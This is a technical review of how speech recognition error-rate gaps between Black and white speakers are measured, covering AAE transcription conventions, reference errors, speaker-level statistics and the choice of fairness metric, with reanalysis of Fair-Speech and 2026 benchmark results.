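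Mojarad and Tang explain that CORAAL transcripts keep the grammar as spoken but use standard spelling for pronunciation. If a speaker says "tes" for "test" or "dat" for "that", the transcript has "test" and "that". Scoring therefore counts an error when a recognizer adds an "is" that the speaker left out, and also when it writes "tes" as pronounced. On a first look through the outputs, Mojarad and Tang noticed that wav2vec 2.0 often spelled words as pronounced, though they did not count the cases, and the model also sometimes wrote a different word or none at all. Part of its high error rate on AAE may thus come from the spelling convention. It makes sense to count "tes" as an error because it is a mistake for someone reading captions, but it is weak evidence that the model failed to pick up the sounds.

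### Six transcripts of the same interviews

The most direct evidence on AAE comes from Heuser, Kendall and colleagues (2024), who collected six transcripts of each of 27 CORAAL files, about 10 hours of audio in total, for *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts*. Humans produced four of the six: the original by linguists who know AAE, a verbatim transcript from the transcription company Rev, a second one from Rev for which the researchers had marked the accent as African American, and a verbatim transcript from another company, Amberscript. Rev's own recognizer and Whisper produced the other two.

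Heuser and colleagues scored the human transcripts against one another, treating one of each pair as a machine's output, and found WERs from about 10% to about 20%, even though the companies' transcripts were all supposed to be verbatim. The two Rev transcripts differed the least, and the linguists' and Amberscript's differed the most. The two recognizers' WERs shifted by about 5 percentage points depending on which human transcript was the reference.

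Heuser and colleagues then tested how many of the differences had one of three causes. Verbatim choices, such as leaving out a filler or a repeated word, accounted for the largest share, followed by AAE grammar. Contractions and short forms like "gonna" accounted for very few. In a later paper, the same group attributed just under 30% of all differences to the three causes combined. The rest remain unexplained and could be mishearings, typing errors or choices that the tests did not cover.

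Heuser and colleagues found differences in grammar most often when they compared the output of Rev's recognizer with the linguists' transcript or with Rev's first transcript. They think Rev's transcribers and recognizer both tend to standardize AAE. Rev's style guide may contribute, because Rev asks transcribers to follow English grammar conventions "while maintaining the integrity of what was spoken", without specifying which has priority in a sentence like "he a pastor". Heuser and colleagues suggest that customers should be able to choose whether a transcript keeps the grammar of their dialect.

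All the speakers in this experiment were Black, so it did not measure how much the choice of transcript changes a racial gap. If a change of style raised both groups' error rates by the same number of points, the gap would stay the same. But a 5-point shift in one group alone would be large compared with current gaps. The most accurate model in the 2026 benchmark had a gap of 5.7 points, with WERs of 8.5% for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers.

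### Scoring against several transcripts

Heuser and colleagues conclude that a single reference transcript may not be enough for firm claims about performance. Several members of the team tried using more than one in *Style-agnostic evaluation of ASR using multiple reference transcripts* (McNamara, del Río Fernández and colleagues, 2024). They aligned a verbatim and an edited transcript of the same audio and joined them into one network. The network forks wherever the transcripts differ, and the scoring program can follow whichever branch is closer to the recognizer's output.

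They tested this on 16 hours of podcasts, among other recordings:

| WER (%) on podcasts | Verbatim reference | Edited reference | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's online service | 11.21 | 9.62 | 5.45 |
| Rev's recognizer, verbatim setting | 8.03 | 12.33 | 5.43 |
| Rev's recognizer, edited setting | 12.47 | 7.06 | 5.24 |

Either of Rev's settings can look more than four points better than the other, depending on which single reference is used for scoring, but the two are almost equal when both references are used. Cleaning rules do not achieve the same thing. When McNamara and colleagues removed fillers, stutters, repetitions and phrases such as "you know" and applied Whisper's normalization rules, OpenAI's WER against the verbatim transcript fell only from 11.21% to 9.23%.

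A second transcript roughly doubles the price of a test set. Adding references can lower WER but never raise it, because the program always picks the best match, and one transcriber's mistake becomes an accepted answer. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

Combined references can also hide errors in AAE. If one transcriber writes "he a pastor" and the other writes "he's a pastor", the combined reference accepts both, so a recognizer isn't penalized for changing the speaker's grammar. McNamara and colleagues also report a stricter score that uses only the words on which both transcribers agree. That score would drop the disputed words, which in AAE often carry the dialect's grammar. Multiple references are therefore useful for fillers and spelling, but researchers who want to measure faithful transcription should keep at least one transcript by people who know AAE and score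 against it separately.

*What Counts as an Error?* (2026) suggests that the choice of reference transcript can also change which models appear better. It scored 11 recognizers on recordings of people who stutter, once against verbatim transcripts and once against edited ones, and the ranking changed substantially. Encoder-decoder models tended to do better on edited transcripts and CTC models on verbatim ones. A comparison of racial gaps between these two designs could also depend on the reference, although none of the studies in this group has tested that.

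Training a model further on the kind of data it will be tested on can also exaggerate its progress. *asr_eval* (2026) followed a Whisper model through such training. Its WER improved by about 3% on the original test transcripts but did not improve on 500 samples that the researchers had relabeled to allow several correct answers, so the model had apparently learned the transcribers' habits. If someone trains a recognizer on part of CORAAL and tests it on the rest, some of the apparent progress on AAE could have the same cause.

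### Errors in the reference

Some differences between transcripts are plain mistakes. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) used a panel of independent recognizers to look for them in VoxPopuli, a standard test set of speeches from the European Parliament. The panel unanimously flagged 1,113 places in 745 recordings where the audio contradicted the reference transcript. A model that has adapted too closely to the test set can reproduce these mistakes, which lowers its WER while making its transcripts less accurate.

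Meta put more effort into the transcripts of Fair-Speech than is usual. Veliche and colleagues describe the steps:

1. Outside vendors transcribed every recording verbatim, in several passes, until three annotations agreed. They kept colloquial and repeated words and spelled out numbers.
2. Meta's own linguistic engineers settled the 10% of cases without agreement.
3. Auditors compared the transcripts with the output of several recognizers, and vendors with knowledge of the relevant culture checked 650 low-confidence cases.
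4. An in-house linguist scored 200 random transcripts and found an error rate of 1.47%.

How much could errors of this size change a gap? The smallest number of edits between two texts behaves like a distance, so a detour through a third text is never shorter than the direct route. If t is the error rate of the transcripts, it follows that, approximately,

true WER − t ≤ measured WER ≤ true WER + t

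The measured gap between two groups can then differ from the true gap by at most the sum of their transcript error rates. With an error rate of 1.47% for each group, the maximum difference is 2.9 percentage points. Transcript errors could not have produced the 12.5-point gap that Veliche and colleagues found with Whisper-small, but they could in principle account for the entire 0.9-point gap between Black and white speakers with the more accurate of Meta's two models.

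This is the worst case. If transcript errors are equally common in both groups and unrelated to the recognizer's errors, they mostly cancel out when one group's WER is subtracted from the other's, but they still shrink the ratio between the two. With true WERs of 4% and 2%, the ratio is 2.0. If transcript errors add 1.47 points to both, it falls to 5.47/3.47, or about 1.6. The same transcript errors shrink the ratio more as recognizers improve.

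The larger worry is that transcripts may contain more errors for one group of speakers than for another. The 1.47% figure is an average over 200 recordings, of which about 59 would be expected to come from Black speakers and 43 from white speakers. Veliche and colleagues do not break it down by ethnicity, and the samples would be too small to reveal a modest difference.

Transcribers who don't know AAE well could widen or narrow the measured gap. Koenecke and colleagues quote a speaker from Princeville who said of a business that "it done changed name", where "done" marks a completed action. Such a transcriber might write "it's changed names". A recognizer that returned the speaker's words correctly would then be scored as making three errors on three reference words, which would widen the gap. If the recognizer also wrote "it's changed names", it would be scored as having no errors, which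 would narrow the gap.

The second outcome is harder to detect. Three annotators can agree on a wrong transcript if none of them knows the construction, and comparing the transcript with recognizer output won't reveal the error if the recognizers make the same mistake. Meta's cultural specialists could have caught such cases, but they checked only 650 of about 26,500 recordings. Nobody has yet published error rates for these transcripts by ethnicity, though annotators fluent in AAE could estimate them roughly from a few hundred recordings per group.

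### Two results for Whisper-small

Veliche and colleagues and, two years later, Ginjala and colleagues tested Whisper-small, a 244-million-parameter version of Whisper, on almost the same number of Fair-Speech recordings. Their results differed, which shows how much the details of testing can matter.

| WER (%) with Whisper-small | 2024 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 4.5 | 10.5 | +6.0 |
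| Native American | 5.3 | 9.7 | +4.4 |
| Hispanic | 5.8 | 7.6 | +1.8 |
| Black | 17.0 | 18.6 | +1.6 |
| Middle Eastern | 8.0 | 9.5 | +1.5 |
| Pacific Islander | 6.0 | 6.4 | +0.4 |
| Asian | 4.9 | 4.6 | −0.3 |

In 2024, the WER for Black speakers was 3.8 times that for white speakers. In 2026 the ratio was 1.8, almost entirely because the WER for white speakers had risen.

Ginjala and colleagues report that they set the language to English, used greedy decoding (choosing the most likely token at each step) and allowed up to 440 tokens per recording. They cleaned both texts with Whisper's own normalizer, which removes punctuation, expands contractions and makes numbers uniform. The 2024 paper names the model versions but gives no decoding settings or normalization rules for Whisper, so a full comparison is impossible.

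Differences in text normalization probably don't explain why the 2024 error rates were lower than the later ones. Fair-Speech transcripts spell out numbers and Whisper often writes digits, so weaker normalization rules in 2024 would have raised the error rates. More generous rules could have lowered them, but are unlikely to have lowered the rate for white speakers by six points while leaving the rate for Asian speakers unchanged.

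Hallucinated text also does not explain Whisper-small's errors for white speakers in 2026. Insertions came to only 0.78% of the reference words, so nearly all of the errors were substitutions and deletions. The recordings and transcripts seem usable, because Qwen3-ASR-0.6B, a small model with an LLM decoder, had a WER of only 3.0% for the same speakers under the same normalization.

Two other patterns in the 2026 results could both be explained by Whisper's output missing text for some long recordings. The WER for white speakers was almost the same for all three sizes of Whisper (10.5%, 9.8% and 9.4%), while for Black speakers it fell from 18.6% to 10.2%. The increase since 2024 was also especially large among people aged 46 to 65, from 5.1% to 12.8%. Whisper takes in 30 seconds of audio at a time, and the longest Fair-Speech recordings last about a minute. Some software processes the rest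 in further windows, and some cuts it off. If older white speakers made more of the long recordings, a cutoff would raise their error rate at every model size and add few insertions.

This is only a guess, and the published results cannot confirm it because neither paper reports recording lengths or deletions by ethnicity. Rerunning Whisper-small with and without the recordings over 30 seconds would be a simple test.

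Until someone does this, the 2026 figures for Whisper should be read with some caution. Ginjala and colleagues write that making Whisper larger "genuinely narrows the ethnicity gap", because its largest version had WERs of 10.2% for Black speakers and 9.4% for white speakers. But the gap is narrow because the error rate for white speakers is high, which remains unexplained. In 2024, an earlier Whisper model of about the same size had WERs of 9.5% for Black speakers and 4.0% for white speakers.

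## Testing whether a gap is real when speakers differ

The 2,141 snippets per group in the 2020 audit came from only 73 Black and 42 white speakers, or about 29 snippets per Black speaker and 51 per white speaker. A person who mumbles or talks fast usually does so in every snippet, so the thirtieth snippet from one speaker adds much less information about the group than the first snippet from someone new. Counting every snippet as a separate observation therefore makes the result look more certain than it is.

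### How many observations a test set contains

The size of this effect depends on the within-speaker correlation, ρ. This is the share of the variation in error rates that lies between speakers rather than between snippets of the same speaker. With m snippets per speaker, the variance of a group's average is larger than it would be for independent snippets by the factor

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The standard error, which measures how far the average would typically move with a new sample, grows by the square root of that factor.

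Koenecke and colleagues reported standard errors of 0.004 for Black speakers and 0.003 for white speakers, about what one gets by treating the snippets as independent. In their data, 23% of Black speakers' snippets and 1.6% of white speakers' snippets had an error rate above 0.5. If the error rates follow a roughly bell-shaped curve, their standard deviations are about 0.20 and 0.14. Dividing these by the square root of 2,141, the number of snippets in each group, gives 0.004 and 0.003.

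The audit did not report ρ, so the value of 0.3 in this table is an assumption.

| | Black speakers | White speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Snippets per speaker | 29 | 51 |
| Growth of the variance if ρ = 0.3 | 9.4 times | 16 times |
| Growth of the standard error | 3.1 times | 4.0 times |
| Published standard error | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| Standard error if ρ = 0.3 | 0.012 | 0.012 |

The 95% confidence interval for the 16-point gap then widens from about 15–17 points to about 13–19 points. Even if ρ were 1, meaning that all snippets from one speaker carried the same information, the gap would be about five standard errors from zero. Unequal numbers of snippets per speaker would widen the intervals somewhat, but chance in the choice of speakers could not plausibly explain a gap this large.

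This calculation accounts only for the choice of speakers within five communities. For a claim about Black and white communities in general, the audit has only five observations, three Black communities and two white ones, and more snippets from them would not add any.

Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, give a formula for the number of speakers each group needs:

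n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here δ is the gap researchers want to detect and σ is the standard deviation of WER between speakers. The two numbers correspond to 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size. If σ is 15 percentage points, a study needs about 35 speakers per group to detect a 10-point gap and about 141 per group to detect a 5-point gap. Recording more utterances per speaker makes the estimate of each person's WER more precise, but the benefit soon diminishes because it doesn't reduce the differences between speakers.

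For the same reason, a test can drop many utterances while losing little information if it keeps the speakers. *ASR-FAIRBENCH* (Rai, Rahangdale and colleagues, 2025) ranks recognizers on a 10% sample of Fair-Speech, which leaves four or five recordings per speaker instead of about 45. If ρ is again 0.3, the sample keeps about 70% of the information in the full set.

No statistical model can fully make up for having very few speakers. Scott and colleagues, who compared groups of four speakers in Washington State, included an effect for each speaker in their statistical test and still reported p < 0.001. But eight people can be divided into two groups of four in only 70 ways, so a test that reshuffles speakers between two groups cannot give a two-sided p-value below 2/70, or about 0.03. Any smaller p-value for a single pair of groups depends on assumptions about how error rates vary among people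 the researchers did not record.

### Resampling speakers instead of utterances

Researchers often estimate uncertainty with a bootstrap, which needs no formula for the standard error. To bootstrap by utterance, they draw utterances at random from the test set, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new set is as large as the original. They compute the new set's WER and repeat this hundreds or thousands of times. The middle 95% of these WERs forms the 95% confidence interval. To bootstrap by speaker, they draw speakers instead and include all the utterances of each speaker drawn.

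Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, compared resampling individual utterances with resampling whole blocks of related utterances. They simulated two recognizers whose true error rates differed by half a point, using 3,000 utterances in blocks of 30. When the correlation within blocks was 0.4, the 95% intervals from resampling utterances contained the true difference only 41% of the time, compared with 96% for resampling blocks. Even when the correlation was 0.05, the utterance intervals contained the true difference only 78% of the time. Block intervals were about 1.5 times as wide as utterance intervals on real conversations and about twice as wide on real meetings. When a test set has no speaker labels, the method in *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation* (2022) first estimates which utterances belong together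 and then resamples those blocks.

The April 2026 benchmark used the utterance bootstrap with 200 resamples. Ginjala and colleagues concluded that the gap between Black and white speakers was statistically significant for eight of the nine models, because the two groups' intervals overlapped only for the largest Whisper model. Requiring that intervals not overlap is a strict test, but these intervals are too narrow because the utterance bootstrap doesn't account for differences between speakers.

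Fair-Speech has about 43 recordings per Black speaker and 46 per white speaker, which allows a rough estimate of how much wider the intervals should be. The last column of this table again assumes ρ is 0.3. Canary-Qwen and Granite-Speech are LLM-based recognizers from NVIDIA and IBM.

| Model | Black–white gap (points) | 95% margin, utterances independent | 95% margin if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
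| wav2vec 2.0 | 15.3 | ±1.1 | ±4.1 |
| Whisper-small | 8.1 | ±1.8 | ±6.8 |
| Whisper-medium | 2.6 | ±1.4 | ±5.2 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 0.8 | ±1.4 | ±5.1 |
| Qwen3-ASR-0.6B | 8.0 | ±0.4 | ±1.5 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 5.7 | ±0.4 | ±1.4 |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 6.8 | ±0.7 | ±2.6 |
| Granite-Speech-2B | 3.5 | ±1.7 | ±6.5 |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 4.5 | ±1.6 | ±5.9 |

Under this assumption, five of the nine gaps are larger than their margins, including those for both Qwen models. The gaps for Whisper-medium and the two Granite models are not.

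The true correlation could well be lower than 0.3. Liu and Peng's results on real recordings imply a value of only about 0.02, but they compared two recognizers on the same speakers, which cancelled out much of what makes a speaker hard to transcribe. Comparing two groups of different people does not cancel it out. For Whisper-medium, a correlation slightly above 0.05 would be enough to make the gap uncertain. Anyone with the benchmark's output could replace this estimate with a proper one by rerunning the bootstrap on speakers.

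The agreement among the nine models is also weaker evidence than agreement among nine separate studies would be. Every model transcribed the same people, so an unusual sample of speakers would affect all nine results.

### A regression with an effect for each speaker

A regression can account for differences between speakers and for other factors at the same time. Liu, Veliche and Peng (2021), in *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR*, proposed a mixed-effects Poisson regression, which several later studies of Fair-Speech adopted. For each utterance, the model is

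log(λ) = log(N) + μ + r + θ × x

- **λ** is the expected number of errors in the utterance. The actual number follows a Poisson distribution, a standard choice for counts. Like the number of insertions, it has no upper limit.
- **log(N)** is the logarithm of the number of words in the reference transcript. It enters without a coefficient of its own, as an "offset", so that an utterance twice as long has twice as many expected errors.
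- **μ** is the group effect, with one value for each group.
- **r** is the speaker effect. Each speaker has one value, which applies to all of that person's utterances. The model treats these values as random draws from a bell-shaped curve with a mean of zero, and estimates its width from the data.
- **x** stands for covariates, meaning any other characteristics the researcher wants to hold constant, such as age, and **θ** for their effects.

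Subtracting log(N) from both sides and exponentiating gives the expected WER:

λ / N = e^μ × e^r × e^(θ × x)

For two speakers with the same r and x, everything but the group effect cancels in the ratio of their WERs, leaving e^(μ₁ − μ₂). If μ is −3.22 for one group and −2.53 for the other, a typical speaker has a WER of 4% in the first group and 8% in the second. The values of μ differ by 0.69, so the second group's WER is e^0.69, or about 2, times the first's.

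Liu and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic data with no true gap, where a valid test should find a false one about 5% of the time. With 100 speakers per group and large differences between speakers, a simple comparison using an utterance bootstrap found a significant gap in 42.6% of 1,000 runs, while the regression found one in 5.2%. In another test, a nuisance factor raised errors by about 11% and was present in 90% of one group's utterances but 10% of the other's. The simple comparison found a false gap in 83.3% of runs, compared with 5.1% for a regression that included the factor.

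They then compared men and women on real recordings. A ratio above 1 means more errors for men.

| Test set | Speakers | Simple ratio (95% interval) | Regression ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, "clean" part | 40 | 0.86 (0.76–0.97) | 0.88 (0.67–1.14) |
| LibriSpeech, "other" part | 33 | 1.34 (1.23–1.46) | 1.28 (0.93–1.76) |
| Meta's voice commands | 95 | 1.08 (0.99–1.20) | 1.15 (0.78–1.72) |

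Under the simple method, the recognizer is significantly better for men on one part of LibriSpeech and significantly better for women on the other. Neither difference is significant when the regression includes a speaker effect. The ratios hardly change, but the intervals widen, which means that 33 or 40 speakers are too few to establish whether there is a gender gap. This does not show that the gap is zero, since the interval for the "other" part still allows for men having 76% more errors.

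Liu (2026), in *Measuring Fairness in Large Audio Language Models via Semantic-Aware Bias Estimation*, repeated the LibriSpeech comparison with Qwen2-Audio, a model that can transcribe speech and answer questions about it. The updated regression treats insertions as Poisson counts, and deletions and substitutions as a share of the reference words, since deletions and substitutions can never exceed the number of those words. On the "clean" part, adding the speaker effect raised the male-to-female ratio from 0.72 to 0.78 and the upper end of its interval from 0.94 to 1.01. Liu interprets the loss of significance as a sign that speakers and wording, rather than gender, largely caused the earlier gap. That conclusion is too strong for this part of LibriSpeech, because the ratio barely changed.

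The Poisson distribution assumes that the variance of the error count equals its mean, but hallucinations produce errors in bursts, which push the variance above the mean. A speaker effect accounts for bursts that recur throughout one person's recordings, but not for a burst confined to one transcript. The regression's intervals may therefore still be too narrow for speech recognition models prone to hallucination.

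### Two different ratios for Fair-Speech

Veliche and colleagues applied the regression to the larger of Meta's two recognizers, which was trained on over 2 million hours of social media video. The estimated ratio of white to Black speakers' WER was 0.51 (95% interval 0.45 to 0.57), so Black speakers had about twice the error rate. But the raw WERs were 4.90% for Black speakers and 4.03% for white speakers, a ratio of only 1.2. Hispanic speakers had a higher raw WER (5.09%) than Black speakers, but the regression estimated their WER at 0.54 times that of Black speakers. The paper does not explain why the raw and regression results differ.

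One possible cause is that the regression compares typical speakers, while a raw WER depends heavily on the speakers with the most errors. Suppose two groups have ten speakers each, and every speaker says the same number of words.

| | Nine speakers | Tenth speaker | Raw WER | Typical speaker's WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 2% each | 22% | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| Group B | 5% each | 5% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

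The last column is an average on the logarithmic scale, which is roughly what the regression estimates. The raw ratio of A to B is 0.80, but the ratio for typical speakers is 0.51. Both are correct, but the raw ratio reflects how many errors the system makes in total, while the other describes what an ordinary member of each group experiences.

For this to explain the Fair-Speech results, the white and Hispanic groups must include a few people with very high error rates, and the Black group relatively fewer, because an equal spread in all groups would cancel out. There is some indirect evidence for such outliers, from recognizers other than Meta's. Herron and colleagues found speakers in Fair-Speech whose average WER was above 1. In the 2026 benchmark, Whisper-small's interval for white speakers was 2.5 points wide, compared with 0.9 for Asian speakers, even though the white group had more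 recordings. This suggests that a small number of recordings contained many of the errors.

Covariates might also explain why the ratio doubled. The paper's equation includes them, but the text lists only the demographic group and the speaker as terms in the model. If Veliche and colleagues added gender, it probably would not have doubled the ratio. The Black group included many men, and men had higher error rates, so holding gender constant should narrow the gap between Black and white speakers.

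The regression may also have used a different set of outputs than the raw figures did. Meta's smaller recognizer, trained only on manually transcribed video, had much larger gaps between ethnic groups.

| Ratio of WERs | Raw, larger recognizer | Raw, smaller recognizer | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| White to Black | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Hispanic to Black | 1.04 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Non-native to native | 1.01 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
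| Men to women | 1.51 | 1.78 | 1.39 |
| Age 46–65 to age 18–22 | 1.22 | 1.06 | 1.31 |

The regression ratios for ethnicity and first language are closer to the smaller recognizer's raw ratios, while those for gender and age are closer to the larger one's, so the pattern does not clearly favor either recognizer. A simple misprint is unlikely because the ethnic ratios are consistent with one another. The paper gives 1.81 for Black to Asian speakers and 0.92 for white to Asian speakers, which implies 0.51 (0.92/1.81) for white to Black speakers. The income ratios are not consistent. Multiplying medium-to-low (1.20) by affluent-to-medium (0.72) gives 0.86, but the paper reports 1.14 for affluent to low.

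Until someone publishes the error counts for each speaker, 0.51 is best read as an estimate for typical speakers, and its disagreement with the raw figures remains unexplained. Citing it as the gap "after controlling for" gender, age or income would also be misleading, because the paper does not say that the model included them.

### What to hold constant

In Fair-Speech, native English speakers have a higher WER than non-native speakers, which is unusual. *Linguistic Distance Segregates Latent Representations in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) found that error rates generally rise the more a speaker's first language differs from English, and that Fair-Speech was the only dataset it studied with the opposite pattern.

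Ginjala and colleagues attributed this pattern to the dataset's ethnic makeup, and a rough calculation supports them. With the larger Whisper model in the 2024 test, native speakers had a WER of 6.1% and non-native speakers 3.8%. Black speakers had 9.5%, and most other groups were near 4%. Suppose that all 180 Black speakers were among the 482 native speakers, which would make them 37% of that group, and that the other native speakers averaged 4%. The WER for native speakers would then be

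0.37 × 9.5% + 0.63 × 4% ≈ 6.0%

which is almost the published figure, even though being a native speaker has no effect of its own in this calculation. Herron and colleagues tested the idea directly with three recognizers. When they separated native speakers by ethnicity, only Black native speakers had clearly higher error rates than the other groups.

They also compared groups that differed in only one characteristic, such as men and women of the same ethnicity, age band, income band and first language. The differences by age and gender were no longer significant, but Black speakers still had higher error rates and white speakers lower ones. Many of these subgroups were small and the results for men and women varied widely, so a modest gender gap could remain. Herron and colleagues also removed speakers with extreme error rates. This keeps one odd recording setup from distorting a group's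 average, but it could also remove people whose way of speaking causes the most recognition errors.

Holding ethnicity constant clarifies the comparison between native and non-native speakers, but controlling for more factors is not always better. *Regression adjustment for causal inference* (Ho, 2025) recommends adjusting for confounders but generally not for mediators, which lie on the path from cause to effect. Adjusting for a mediator removes part of the effect under study, an error known as over-adjustment. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) likewise warns that tests for discrimination can distort the estimated disparity by leaving out a relevant factor or including an irrelevant one.

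Gender is the easiest case because a person's race does not determine it. The large number of men among Fair-Speech's Black speakers is an accident of recruitment, and a racial comparison should correct for it. A single corrected figure can still hide that the racial gap differs by gender. In the 2020 audit, the gap was wider among men than among women, so an overall gap depends on the proportion of men in the sample.

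Whether to adjust for income is harder to decide because discrimination affects what people earn. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* explains that the answer can depend on when social position is measured, since position at birth may be a confounder because of earlier historical processes, whereas adult income is more likely to be a mediator. Fair-Speech records adult income. If lower earnings lead some Black users to buy phones with worse microphones, the resulting errors are part of the gap those users experience, and adjusting for income would hide them. The adjustment makes sense for a narrower question, such as whether Black and white speakers with similar incomes have different error rates.

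The same reasoning applies to dialect. Many Black Americans speak AAE because they grew up in communities where others do, and AAE is probably the main way race affects a recognizer's output. If the gap disappeared after a study adjusted for dialect density, this would support dialect as the cause, as the low error rates in Rochester already do, but it would not mean the recognizer works equally well for Black and white users. The 2020 audit could not have made this adjustment across its two groups because it measured dialect density only in Black speakers' snippets.

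Liu's work adds the wording of each utterance as a covariate, using numbers that represent the meaning of the reference transcript. In a simulation where men mostly asked easy questions and women hard ones, men's answers scored 12% higher, and the difference disappeared once the regression included the wording. Removing the effect of question difficulty was right in that case because the difficulty had nothing to do with gender. In real conversation, the wording can include AAE grammar, as in "he a pastor". Holding the wording constant would remove from the gap any errors caused by that grammar and leave mainly those caused by pronunciation.

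Over-adjustment can make a gap look smaller, but *Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can also exaggerate an effect or reverse its direction when the path through the mediator works against the other paths. In the paper's simulated example, more education raises the risk of breast cancer by 2 percentage points overall, but by 13 points after adjusting for smoking, because educated women smoke less. Wording could work the same way in speech recognition. In the 2020 audit, Black speakers' snippets were on average easier for three public language models to predict than white speakers' snippets, which should have helped the recognizers transcribe them. Holding predictability constant would remove that advantage and probably make the racial gap larger.

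## Expressing the gap as a difference, a ratio or a score

Most researchers reduce the groups' error rates to a single figure for the gap, which can be a difference, a ratio or a score. The choice can change which recognizer looks fairest.

### Five common measures

In these formulas, b is the WER for Black speakers and w is the WER for white speakers.

| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
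|---|---|---|
| Absolute difference | b − w | How many more errors per 100 words do Black speakers get? |
| Relative gap | (b − w) / w | By what percentage is their error rate higher? |
| Max/min ratio | highest group WER / lowest group WER | How many times the best-served group's error rate does the worst-served group have? |
| Worst-group WER | highest group WER | How inaccurate is the system for the group it serves worst? |
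| Share above a threshold | utterances with a WER above the threshold / all utterances, for each group | How often do people in a group get a transcript too poor to use? |

The relative gap and the simple ratio b/w carry the same information, since a relative gap of 203% is a ratio of 3.03. Researchers choose the two groups in advance for both of these measures and for the absolute difference. The max/min ratio compares whichever groups have the highest and lowest error rates, so the pair can differ from one recognizer to the next.

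*Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) also lists measures that use every group's error rate, such as the standard deviation across groups and the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. These are useful with many groups but don't show which group has the high error rate.

### Nine models and seven ethnic groups

The April 2026 benchmark by Ginjala and colleagues shows how much the choice of measure matters. They chose nine models based on leaderboard results, popularity and their own computing budget: wav2vec 2.0, three sizes of Whisper and five models with an LLM as decoder. They tested all nine on Fair-Speech and on about 16,400 sentences from Common Voice, then repeated the tests on degraded audio. In a baseline test on the "clean" part of LibriSpeech, every model had a WER between 1.5% and 3.5%, so all nine can transcribe easy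 speech well.

Their results by ethnicity on undegraded Fair-Speech recordings were:

| WER (%) | Black | White | Native American | Hispanic | Asian | Pacific Islander | Middle Eastern | Max/min ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec2-large | 41.6 | 26.3 | 27.3 | 30.2 | 28.7 | 30.4 | 32.5 | 1.58 |
| Whisper-small | 18.6 | 10.5 | 9.7 | 7.6 | 4.6 | 6.4 | 9.5 | 4.04 |
| Whisper-medium | 12.4 | 9.8 | 7.5 | 6.2 | 3.8 | 4.1 | 7.6 | 3.28 |
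| Whisper-large-v3 | 10.2 | 9.4 | 7.4 | 5.6 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 6.1 | 3.13 |
| Qwen3-ASR-0.6B | 11.0 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 5.8 | 3.68 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 8.5 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 3.03 |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 11.7 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 3.47 |
| Granite-Speech-2B | 13.4 | 10.0 | 6.2 | 5.6 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 6.3 | 2.53 |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 12.1 | 7.6 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 6.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 | 2.28 |

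Four of these models are enough to show the problem. I calculated the differences and Black–white ratios from the published rates before rounding.

| | Black–white difference (points) | Black–white ratio | Max/min ratio | Worst-group WER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec2-large | 15.3 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 41.6 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 0.8 | 1.09 | 3.13 | 10.2 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 5.7 | 3.03 | 3.03 | 8.5 |
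| Granite-Speech-8B | 4.5 | 1.60 | 2.28 | 12.1 |

Three of the four models rank best on at least one measure and worst on another. Whisper-large-v3 has the smallest Black–white difference and ratio because its error rate for white speakers is almost as high as for Black speakers, but it has the highest max/min ratio because its error rate for Asian speakers is much lower (3.3%). Wav2vec2-large has the lowest max/min ratio but by far the highest error rate for every group. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B has the highest Black–white ratio of the four but the lowest error rate for Black speakers of any model in the benchmark.

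Ginjala and colleagues call this last result a "measurement paradox" and write that Qwen3-ASR-1.7B has the "highest relative gap", at 203%. The two measures do conflict, but five models in their own table have larger relative gaps between their worst-served and best-served groups, from 213% for Whisper-large-v3 to 304% for Whisper-small. Even if the claim is only about Black and white speakers, the smaller Qwen model has a larger gap, at 267%.

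They also recommend Granite-Speech-8B for "ethnicity fairness" because of its low max/min ratio, but it had a higher WER than Qwen3-ASR-1.7B for all seven groups. It made 3.6 more errors per 100 words for Black speakers and 4.8 more for white speakers. Although a ratio can be a good reason to investigate a recognizer, it doesn't give much reason to prefer one that is worse for every group.

### Choosing the comparison group

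Two studies can both report a relative gap but calculate it from different baselines. With Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, the WER for Black speakers is 203% above the WER for white speakers but only 79% above the 4.7% average for all Fair-Speech recordings. The gap from the average is smaller partly because Black speakers made 29% of the recordings, so their higher WER raises the average. With Whisper-large-v3, the WERs for Black and white speakers are both above the average, by 32% and 21% respectively.

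Herron and colleagues note that most studies compare each group with the whole dataset in this way. They recommend averaging WER for each speaker and then across speakers, so that people with many recordings don't dominate their group. The overall average still depends on the dataset's ethnic makeup.

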